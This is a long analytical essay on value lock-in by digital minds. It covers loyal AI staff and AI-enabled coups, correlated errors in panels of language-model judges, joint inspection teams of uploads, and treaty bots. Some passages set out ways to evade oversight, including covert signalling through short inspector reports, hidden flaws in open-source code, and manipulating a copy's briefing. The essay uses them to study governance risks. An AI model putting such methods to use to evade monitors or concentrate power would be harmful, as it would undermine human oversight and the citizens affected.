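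Rebellions usually need soldiers to join in or stand aside, and loyal digital soldiers would do neither. The institution could also assign each resident a full-time digital watcher. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, the hardware for each watcher would cost about $88,000 a year. They cite past periods in which computing prices fell by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after twenty years.

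They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because an attack on a highly centralised government might do damage everywhere at once. A staff of identical copies, all open to the same tricks, would increase that risk.

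Only the threat from ageing would disappear as soon as uploads existed. The other threats would not fully fade until the institution had overwhelming power, so its founders would be most vulnerable while they were still trying to gain it.

### What a million years would require

If an institution has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its founding values each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of keeping them for 1,000 years (0.999^1,000) and practically no chance of keeping them for a million. To have an even chance of keeping them for a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.00007 per cent, or one in 1.4 million.

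Natural disasters alone could exceed this limit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, which is 0.0001 per cent a year at a constant rate. But they argue that digital minds would be much hardier than humans. Digital minds would be immune to pandemics and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked out the sun.

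The yearly risk can be higher at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then for forty, and so on. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each period. Over the first ten years, that is about 0.5 per cent a year, five times the rate in the earlier example. The government would still have a 42 per cent chance of surviving seventeen periods, which add up to more than a million years. If its chance of failing also halved from each period to the next, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely.

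This assumes the government can keep finding ways to reduce its risk, but a few decades of experience would teach it little about dangers that arise once in 100,000 years.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think their arguments about storage and disruption are solid. They are less sure about making AI systems loyal and keeping them loyal, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since complete stagnation would be enough. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

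Estimates of what will actually happen are lower. In a passage reprinted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. There is little evidence for either figure, because nobody has yet had the technology that would make such a government durable.

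### Whether five judges are better than one

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose removing random drift by having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, then taking the majority view. If five judges each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. But if the judges are copies that all make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single judge.

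Panels of current AI systems fall between these extremes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

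Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With r at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. Identical copies with identical briefings would have an r of 1, so together they would be equivalent to one vote.

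Suppose, to match this correlation, that the five judges all make the same judgment 39 per cent of the time and judge independently otherwise. The majority will then be wrong 4.4 per cent of the time, about five times as often as with full independence. Adding more judges cannot bring this error rate below 3.9 per cent.

Briefing the copies differently might help less than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI systems that check product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. Changing a model's prompt therefore added little compared with using a different kind of model. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although they outperformed every individual judge.

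A legal test gave a worse result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

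More capable models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a shared answer is right. In a small comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from two companies were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

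If a court of restored founders always agreed on hard cases, that would be a reason to suspect that its members were making the same mistakes. Five independent judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time would be unanimous in only 59 per cent of cases. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that disagreement becomes almost certain as such a panel grows, even though its majority becomes more reliable.

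Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend voting as a remedy for purely random drift, and these findings don't undermine that use. And if the constitution means whatever Helen meant by it, her prejudices are part of what the institution is supposed to preserve. But her copies would also share her factual mistakes and her weakness for certain kinds of argument. Adding founders who disagreed with her would make the errors less alike, but the court would then face the contradictions that arise when different minds vote on linked questions, and it would no longer have a single set of values to preserve.

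### The power of whoever briefs the founder

Helen had no opinion about resets when she saved her state. A copy of her will form one, and that opinion may depend on how an official describes a reset. One official might tell the copy that a nightly reset is like forgetting a day, and another that the person who lived through that day is gone for ever. Both would be honest, since philosophers disagree about which description is right.

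If the first copy allows resets and the second forbids them, the briefing affects the answer. But nothing in the saved state determines which briefing was right. The government could start a thousand copies and adopt the majority's answer, but it would be making new law in Helen's name.

She also has an interest in the case, because the government resets her after every ruling. If she rules that nightly resets are slavery, the procedure that produced her ruling may be illegal too. Officials who wanted to keep the procedure could dismiss her ruling as drift and start another copy of Helen.

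A dishonest official could get the answer he wants from Helen without lying to her. Suppose one honest briefing in ten would lead her to that answer. If he secretly tries 22 different briefings on copies of her, he has a 90 per cent chance of finding one that works, which he can then use in the public hearing. The government could reduce this danger by publishing a record of every copy it starts and by letting both sides write their own briefings.

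It could also let Helen spend a year studying the modern world for herself, which would hardly delay the case if she ran fast enough. But she might change her mind during that year, and the institution would want a less informed copy of Helen to check her. Such a long education would weaken the claim that the founder is deciding, though relying on a short briefing instead would give power to whoever wrote it.

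Voters would find it hard to hold such a ruler to account. If the government deletes each copy after her ruling, nobody can ask her to explain it. The next copy will not remember it and may not agree with it. Removing a copy would make no difference, because the government would start another from the same state. Citizens could question her if the government kept each copy running, but she would then accumulate experience, which the resets are meant to prevent.

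### What resets cost in competence

Autocrats already make worse decisions because they value loyalty. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a theory of why dictators make disastrous decisions, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union or Saddam Hussein's on Kuwait. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose later. He then values loyalty over competence, and better-informed subordinates cannot stop his mistakes. Repression and bad decisions reinforce each other.

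Copies could avoid part of this trade-off, because a government could save founders and officials who were both loyal and able. But the restored copies would lack anything the originals had learned after they were saved. A government that feared drift would also trust its most experienced officials least, so they would need approval from people who knew less about the problem. For example, fresh copies might overrule a minister who correctly warned against a war after watching a neighbouring country for ten years.

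Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can reply that a dominant institution doesn't have to be efficient, since it has no rival to exploit its mistakes. This is a good argument that the institution could survive. But it also means that the institution's subjects would suffer from its incompetence, and they could neither replace it nor move somewhere better governed.

### Lock-in without a single ruler

Rules can become permanent even if nobody has a coherent plan to keep them. Suppose ten lineages share a government, and each can veto any change. If each has an independent 50% chance of supporting a reform, only about one reform in a thousand will pass. The existing rules will stay in force even if they contradict one another and every lineage dislikes them.

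Vetoes of this kind don't protect a state from outsiders. From the mid-seventeenth century, a single deputy's objection could end a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament and cancel the laws it had passed. The veto obstructed reform for more than a century and helped leave the country too weak to stop its neighbours dividing it up.

MacAskill describes conditions in which outsiders would be less of a threat. If advanced technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer, as he thinks it might for star systems, the first groups to acquire territory could keep it indefinitely, whether or not they agreed about anything else. Individuals could also entrench values without coordinating. A religious zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could change his faith. People who designed new minds to share their morals would lose the chance that a new generation might improve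 on those morals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise think that the world's values might stabilise by default, without a dominant institution. This could happen if people stopped ageing, no major technologies remained to be invented, and everyone had loyal AI systems equally good at serving any goal.

A coherent agent could also respond to new circumstances. A government whose members can veto one another's proposals might have no rule about copying voters and be unable to agree on one, while Helen's government could extend its ban on slavery to cover resets. Preserving a purpose as the world changes therefore takes something closer to a single agent. But a divided group can still freeze its rules, so disagreement among rulers is not enough to protect citizens from entrenchment.

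### Stability that voters can undo

Some things may be worth making permanent, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest basic human rights as an example. They also point out that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values. The stability they think might be good leaves room for democratic votes, since a government that could defeat any rebellion could still give up power when it lost an election.

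There is also a case for agreeing on some of this early. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a post for Forethought, compares such agreements to insurance, which can benefit both a householder and an insurer only if they agree to it before lightning strikes. Two parties that don't know which of them will control the first digital army might both agree that the winner must keep holding elections. Once one of them controls it, that party has much less reason to agree.

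In a democratic version of the scheme, the staff would be loyal to a procedure instead of to Helen. They would hold an election every four years, obey the winner, and refuse any order to cancel the next one. Resetting a guard would then protect the voters' power to change everything except that procedure.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as an election. The referendum with 40,001 copies showed that different rules about who may vote can produce different winners. If a restored Helen chose the rules, she could use them to choose the winners, and the founders would still rule. Voters would therefore need the power to overrule her and to retire her permanently.

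But voters who could change everything could also abolish elections. If there were a 1 per cent chance at each election that a majority would do so, elections would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds, or 400 years. If abolition needed a second vote at the next election, and the two votes were independent, the risk would fall to 0.01 per cent and the chance of survival would rise to 99 per cent. But votes are rarely independent. The same panic could lead voters to approve abolition both times, and the winners of the first vote would be in office during the second. A longer gap between the votes would strengthen this protection.

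The procedure would also have to cover how new voters are created. MacAskill notes that a future dictator might not need to spy on people, because he could have them designed to support him. Such a population could hold free elections indefinitely without threatening his rule.

The greatest danger is that a permanent democracy would need some of the same mechanisms as a permanent dictatorship. Anyone who took control of its staff, or altered the procedure they served, would gain their loyalty. Caplan warns that a world government formed to prevent catastrophes might be a greater threat than the catastrophes. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, disputes MacAskill's account of lock-in but endorses his call for more experiments with policies and institutions. A single world constitution would leave little room for such experiments.

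The case for stability is therefore strongest when only a few things are fixed, such as regular elections, a funded right to leave and a ban on slavery, and when several countries adopt them separately. Founders could also make the staff's authority lapse every twenty years unless voters renewed it, so that short periods of security could not become permanent rule without anyone choosing it. However, the government would be briefly weak at each renewal, and a rival could plan for that.

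## Inspectors drawn from rival groups

Citizens may be unable to remove a government staffed by loyal copies, but rival governments might still restrain it. Shulman ends his paper on superorganisms by proposing that powers that distrust one another form joint inspection teams, each with copies from every side, to check that nobody is breaking their treaties. He wants such treaties mainly to stop lineages from racing to adopt ever riskier alterations to their minds. Shulman calls these techniques extraordinary, but conventional ones would work badly against a collective that acts as one.

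### Why ordinary accountability would fail

Criminal law assumes that people fear punishment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this assumption fails for minds who will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Suppose a lineage sends a copy of one of its members, Marta, to sabotage a rival's power station. She expects the lineage to delete her that evening anyway, so the threat of prison doesn't deter her. If the police catch her, the lineage loses one copy and can start another within minutes.

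A government could try to shut down the whole lineage, but the copies might be running in many countries. If 10,000 copies were spread evenly over twenty countries, a country that seized every computer on its soil would stop only 500. The other 9,500 could replace the losses if about one in nineteen copied herself.

Elections would fail because of the government's speed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that working uploads would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. A government running that fast would live through 4,000 years in a four-year term. If a human court took thirty days to hear an emergency case against it, the government would have 82 years of its own time to finish what it was doing.

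In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggests calling elections more often if technological change becomes ten or a hundred times faster. Shortening a four-year term in proportion would mean an election about every five months at ten times the speed, about every two weeks at a hundred times, and every 35 hours at a thousand times. Human voters could not keep up with the last of these. They could appoint uploaded auditors who ran as fast as the government, but if elections stayed four years apart, the auditors would also live through thousands of years between them.

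The law could instead limit how fast a government may run. A thousand copies at human speed would cost about as much to run as one copy at a thousand times that speed, so a limit would hardly reduce how much work a government could do. But it would stop the government from making a long series of decisions before anyone could respond to the first. A country that obeyed the limit alone would be highly vulnerable to a faster rival, so countries would have to adopt it together, and they would need inspectors to enforce it.

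### Why rulers have needed other people

Governments have also had to persuade people to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and soldiers often refuse to help with coups. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the outcry helped force Nixon from office within a year.

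This check often fails. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But a plotter rarely knows in advance who will refuse. Suppose a president needs 1,000 officers for a coup, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing and warning parliament. The chance that none refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If the officers are copies from one saved state who all react in the same way, the chance is 99 per cent. The president could also learn how they would react beforehand by describing the plan to one copy and then deleting her.

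Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about AI systems, but their argument applies equally to loyal copies. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would lose most of their force, because the new ruler could replace anyone who stopped work with copies. The ruler could also replace the human allies who had helped with the coup. Taxpayers would matter less too, since the copies' work could fund the government. Governments funded by oil or minerals tend to be less accountable than those that depend on taxing their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded by its own copies.

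In the interview, Shulman says that democracies survive partly because the losing side expects decent treatment and another chance to win, so it does better by following the rules. He adds that a government that could hold power without anyone's help would have much less reason to offer its opponents either.

### How a joint team would work

Suppose copies of Marta run one state and copies of a man called Ivo run its rival. Both governments would like to ban a new weapon, but neither will sign a treaty unless it can check that the other is complying. Marta's government also doesn't want Ivo's inspectors in its laboratories, because they could use what they learned to attack it.

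In Shulman's scheme, every team includes a copy of Marta and a copy of Ivo. They run inside a program that protects them from tampering, and anyone can read its source code. They inspect the same sensor feeds together, so the host can't show a false picture to only one of them. Their messages to the outside world must be short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them. Each can also raise the alarm independently, so Ivo's copy can report a weapon even if Marta's copy denies it exists.

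Operators regularly return both inspectors to saved states, which erases their memory of any secrets they have seen. Shulman thinks a country could then admit the teams without fearing that they would help an attacker, except to punish that country for breaking the treaty.

The scheme uses the rivals' distrust of each other. Ivo's copy has good reason to look hard for weapons in Marta's country, and Marta's copy has good reason to make sure he doesn't falsely report finding any. Because the copies come from different lineages, a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the other than if both were copies of the same person.

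Short messages would limit leaks but not prevent them. If an inspector sent one yes-or-no report an hour, he could pass on a 256-digit binary encryption key in under eleven days. Resetting him to a saved copy wouldn't stop him, because his government could teach him a rule for which digit to send at which hour before the copy was made. But about half of his reports would have to be false alarms, which people would notice. Reports that nearly always read "no violation" carry very little information, provided the inspector must send them at fixed times.

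Resets would make gradual changes harder to notice. A factory that added one suspicious machine a month would look normal every day to inspectors who remembered only that day. The team could leave notes for its successors in a sealed archive inside the host country, but somebody might steal the archive.

False alarms could be more dangerous than leaks. If there were 1,000 teams of two, and each inspector had a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a mistaken alarm on any day, there would be a false alarm about every five days. With ten inspectors on each team, one from each of ten lineages, there would be about one a day. An alarm should therefore lead to a second inspection rather than a missile strike. If Marta's and Ivo's copies still disagreed, fresh copies from neutral lineages could study the same recordings.

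The teams would have to run as fast as the people they watched, probably on computers close to theirs. According to *The Age of Em*, uploads running at 1,000 times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals from further away arrive too late. The host's police could therefore often reach the inspectors' computers easily. If human leaders took an hour to answer an alarm, a collective running at that speed would have about six weeks of its own time to prepare for their response.

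### Punishing a whole group

Even perfect detection is useless unless someone can punish the violation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming sanctions at a group's goals or at whoever created its members. A fine would hurt a lineage that wanted to get rich, and a trade ban might hurt one that wanted its country to prosper. But if a lineage cared only about protecting a city, the most effective threat would be against the city, whose residents had done nothing wrong. Punishing the creators works only if they are still around and care about something other than the group's cause. It might be better for each lineage to deposit money or computers with a neutral party, which would keep them if the lineage broke the treaty.

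Clans that answer for their members' crimes are a historical parallel. The legal historian Mark Weiner gives a financial analogy in *The Paradox of Modern Individualism*. If your cousin gives a bad cheque to someone from another family, that person's brother can claim against your house. You therefore have a strong reason to keep your cousin honest, and you are much better placed to do it than a stranger.

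Like a clan, a lineage of uploads would be better placed than any foreign inspector to restrain its own members, but the parallel is weak when it comes to motive. Clan members restrain their cousins because they fear for their own homes and lives, whereas members of a superorganism would restrain one another only to protect what the group cared about.

Holding a whole lineage of uploads liable for its members' crimes could severely limit individual freedom. June, who branched off from Iris thirty years ago and opposes her politics, could lose her savings for a crime that Iris's newer copies committed. It would be fairer to hold liable only the copies who share money and a chain of command, but a lineage could then shield its assets by putting its saboteurs in a separate organisation with no money.

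Group liability can also start feuds, because the injured side decides for itself what it is owed. Weiner adds that automatic weapons can turn these feuds into cycles of escalating violence. In *Rule of the Clan*, a review of Weiner's book, Peter (2014) finds it convincing that nobody can safely suppress feuds before something like the modern rule of law exists. Marta's and Ivo's states would have no court above them. If Ivo's government confiscated Marta's property over a disputed alarm, her government might see this as theft and retaliate.

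### Inspectors who forget

Governments could also use forgetful inspectors at home. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector with full access to a private computer could report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of the search. *The Age of Em* describes police copies who do the same, as well as "safes", sealed programs that release only a single yes or no.

A safe could help democracies check decisions that depend on secrets. Suppose a minister wants to go to war because of intelligence she can't publish. A copy of an opposition leader could enter a safe, read the file, question a copy of the minister, and send out only "yes, I would support this" or "no, I wouldn't". The opposition leader would learn what she would have concluded, without learning any of the secrets.

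Her voters would still have to take the answer on trust, because the copy who read the file would be gone and the leader could not tell anyone why she had agreed. The answer might also depend on how officials had presented the case, as with Helen's rulings on the constitution. The safe would therefore give the opposition a real check on the minister but give the public very little.

Forgetting protects people's secrets, but it doesn't limit what inspectors may look for. An inspector who could find an illegal copy of someone and forget everything else could find a banned pamphlet the same way. People might search one another's computers far more often if they believed that searches no longer invaded privacy. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of cryptography may make some things easier to hide. A treaty might then have to force people to unlock their files for inspectors, which would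 give the inspectors even more power.

### Enforcers that both sides build

Two powers could create a single new mind that wanted only to enforce their treaty, instead of putting rivals on an inspection team. Bostrom and Shulman call such minds "treaty bots" and think they would need at least human-level intelligence for many purposes. Treaty bots could enforce terms that depend on judgement, which legal contracts handle badly, such as a promise not to undermine the other side's government. They would not necessarily help the two sides agree on terms.

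Each side would have to be sure that the treaty bot wasn't secretly working for the other. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways to achieve this. The two sides could build it together, so that both understood how it worked. This fails if either side can't detect a subtle flaw or hidden function that the other has added. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could inspect it. This fails if the less skilled side can't design anything capable enough.

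Joint construction therefore suits powers of roughly equal skill, and design by the weaker side can work when the gap in skill is moderate. Neither method works when the gap is very large, which is also when the weaker side most needs protection.

Shulman has become more cautious about relying on open software. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he says that exchanging source code is not enough, because people have deliberately hidden weaknesses in open-source projects. Even a record of every change and every programmers' meeting might not reveal such weaknesses. His earlier proposal relies on an open-source program to protect the inspectors, and a hidden flaw in that program could let one government take over every team at once.

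He also suggests a partial solution, in which a weaker power uses its own systems to cross-examine a stronger power's system, since checking an argument is usually easier than finding one. Rules that required consistent answers or filmed experiments would make lies harder to sustain, so the weaker side could learn something from a system it didn't trust.

Joint teams are easier to trust than a treaty bot, which is a new mind to both sides. Marta's government only has to trust a copy of Marta, whom it has known for years, and the program she runs in. Uploads might therefore make better inspectors than newly designed minds, even if the uploads were less intelligent.

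### Sharing control of armed force

Inspectors can report a coup, but only someone with armed force can stop one. Bostrom and Shulman say that societies should build autonomous police and armies only under the joint control of several groups. Forethought suggests ways to do this:

- Each officer could command only a small group of machines, so that a general would have to go through many subordinates to use them all.
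- Large forces could require approval from several people, with more approvals for bigger changes in their objectives, and courts could have a veto.
- Governments could buy from several independent suppliers, so that no single one could corrupt the whole army.
- Machines could have a simple off-switch that humans controlled and that didn't depend on the machine's own judgement.

Dividing command among many officers helps only if the officers differ. If they were all copies of one person, the general would again need to persuade only that one person. Requiring more approvals makes a coup harder, but it also slows the response to a real invasion, a serious drawback when an enemy can live through a month in 45 minutes.

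The forces themselves could also refuse illegal orders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman adds that they would have to resist anyone who tried to reprogram them illegally, because otherwise a plotter could remove the refusal first. He wants rival factions to jointly audit the forces' motives and a large supermajority to approve them. He compares this to the US Federal Election Commission, which includes members of both main parties.

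But it is sometimes unclear which orders are illegal. Shulman mentions Latin American crises in which the president and congress each claimed to be in the right and the army settled the dispute by choosing a side. An army of near-identical minds would probably choose the same side all at once, so whoever had shaped its understanding of the constitution would win. An army drawn from several lineages might split, which could prevent a coup but could also start a civil war.

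Giving earlier saved states a veto could protect a member of a collective from engineered consent. It could also help to stop anyone from gradually changing the forces' loyalties. For instance, each side could store copies of all the inspectors when it signed the treaty. Before Marta's government could use a retrained version of her as an inspector, the stored copies of both Marta and Ivo would examine that version. They might notice that she had become less willing to report her own side. But they would know nothing about weapons invented since the treaty, so they might also veto training that the inspectors needed to recognise those weapons.

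### To whom the inspectors would answer

Within a team, Marta's and Ivo's copies hold each other to account because each can see and report what the other does. Either government can respond by expelling the inspectors or ending the treaty. Rival powers would therefore have most of what accountability requires, including information and the ability to impose consequences.

Ordinary members of each collective would gain much less. The inspectors would look for forbidden weapons, not mistreatment, so Marta's government could reset every copy who criticised it and still pass every inspection. The treaty could guarantee members certain rights, such as a funded right to leave, but both governments would have to agree to this, and they might both prefer to be free to treat their own members as they liked.

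The public would be in the weakest position. Shulman proposes that the teams observe and test every citizen in the world for violations. Citizens could read the teams' messages, but they couldn't dismiss the inspectors, and they couldn't question them about what they had seen because the inspectors would no longer remember it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that peace between countries might become harder to maintain if governments could reliably prevent revolts against their war policies.

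Citizens could have their own inspectors on every team, chosen by election or by lot, with the same power to raise an alarm. But rival governments want inspectors to forget what they saw, and inspectors who forget can't explain their judgments to voters. One compromise is to seal the recordings of each inspection and publish them a few years later, when most of the secrets would be out of date. That delay would be tolerable for human governments, but if a government ran at 1,000 times human speed, even a one-year delay would feel to its members like a thousand years before anyone had to answer for a decision.

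It would also be unsafe to put a single supreme committee above the inspectors. Forethought considers training AI systems to defer to a committee that interprets their rules, but objects that the committee could then stage a coup. Perfectly obedient inspectors would accept the committee's claim to all the powers of government, whereas an army today would probably ignore a supreme court that made the same claim.

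### A check on a singleton, or the start of one

Shulman says that scaling up his scheme could unite many superorganisms into a global singleton. He partly welcomes this as a way to end the race between lineages, but the inspection teams that restrain each power would also create a system that could control everyone.

In a reply to Weiner, the economist Arnold Kling describes how something similar may have happened in human history. He draws on *Violence and Social Orders*, by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast. They argue that the most basic way to create order is for powerful groups to form a ruling coalition and extract wealth from everyone else. Each group gets enough that it does better by staying in the coalition than by fighting. The coalition also suppresses organisations it doesn't control, because any of them might become a rival.

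Marta's and Ivo's governments could easily end up in such a coalition. They would start by making sure that neither built the forbidden weapon. They would also want to stop anyone else from building it, and they would already have inspectors everywhere. Both might then see a new political party or an independent lineage as a threat. Bostrom and Shulman point out more generally that better coordination at one level can weaken coordination at another, as when companies form a cartel and resist regulation.

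Whether the coalition was a check or a singleton would depend largely on whether its members could leave. If Ivo's state could expel the teams and still defend itself, the two governments would be independent powers with a treaty. If they had handed all their weapons to joint forces, neither could leave, and there would be one highest authority even if each kept its own flag and elections.

It would also matter whether outsiders could join. Kling notes that in some countries, notably the Western democracies, ruling coalitions gradually gave outsiders access to political and economic power. A coalition of superorganisms might do the same, but would probably have less reason to. Earlier rulers needed outsiders as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, which gave them bargaining power. A government of copies would not need them for any of this, so the public's best chance of winning places on the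 teams would come before the copies had taken over that work.
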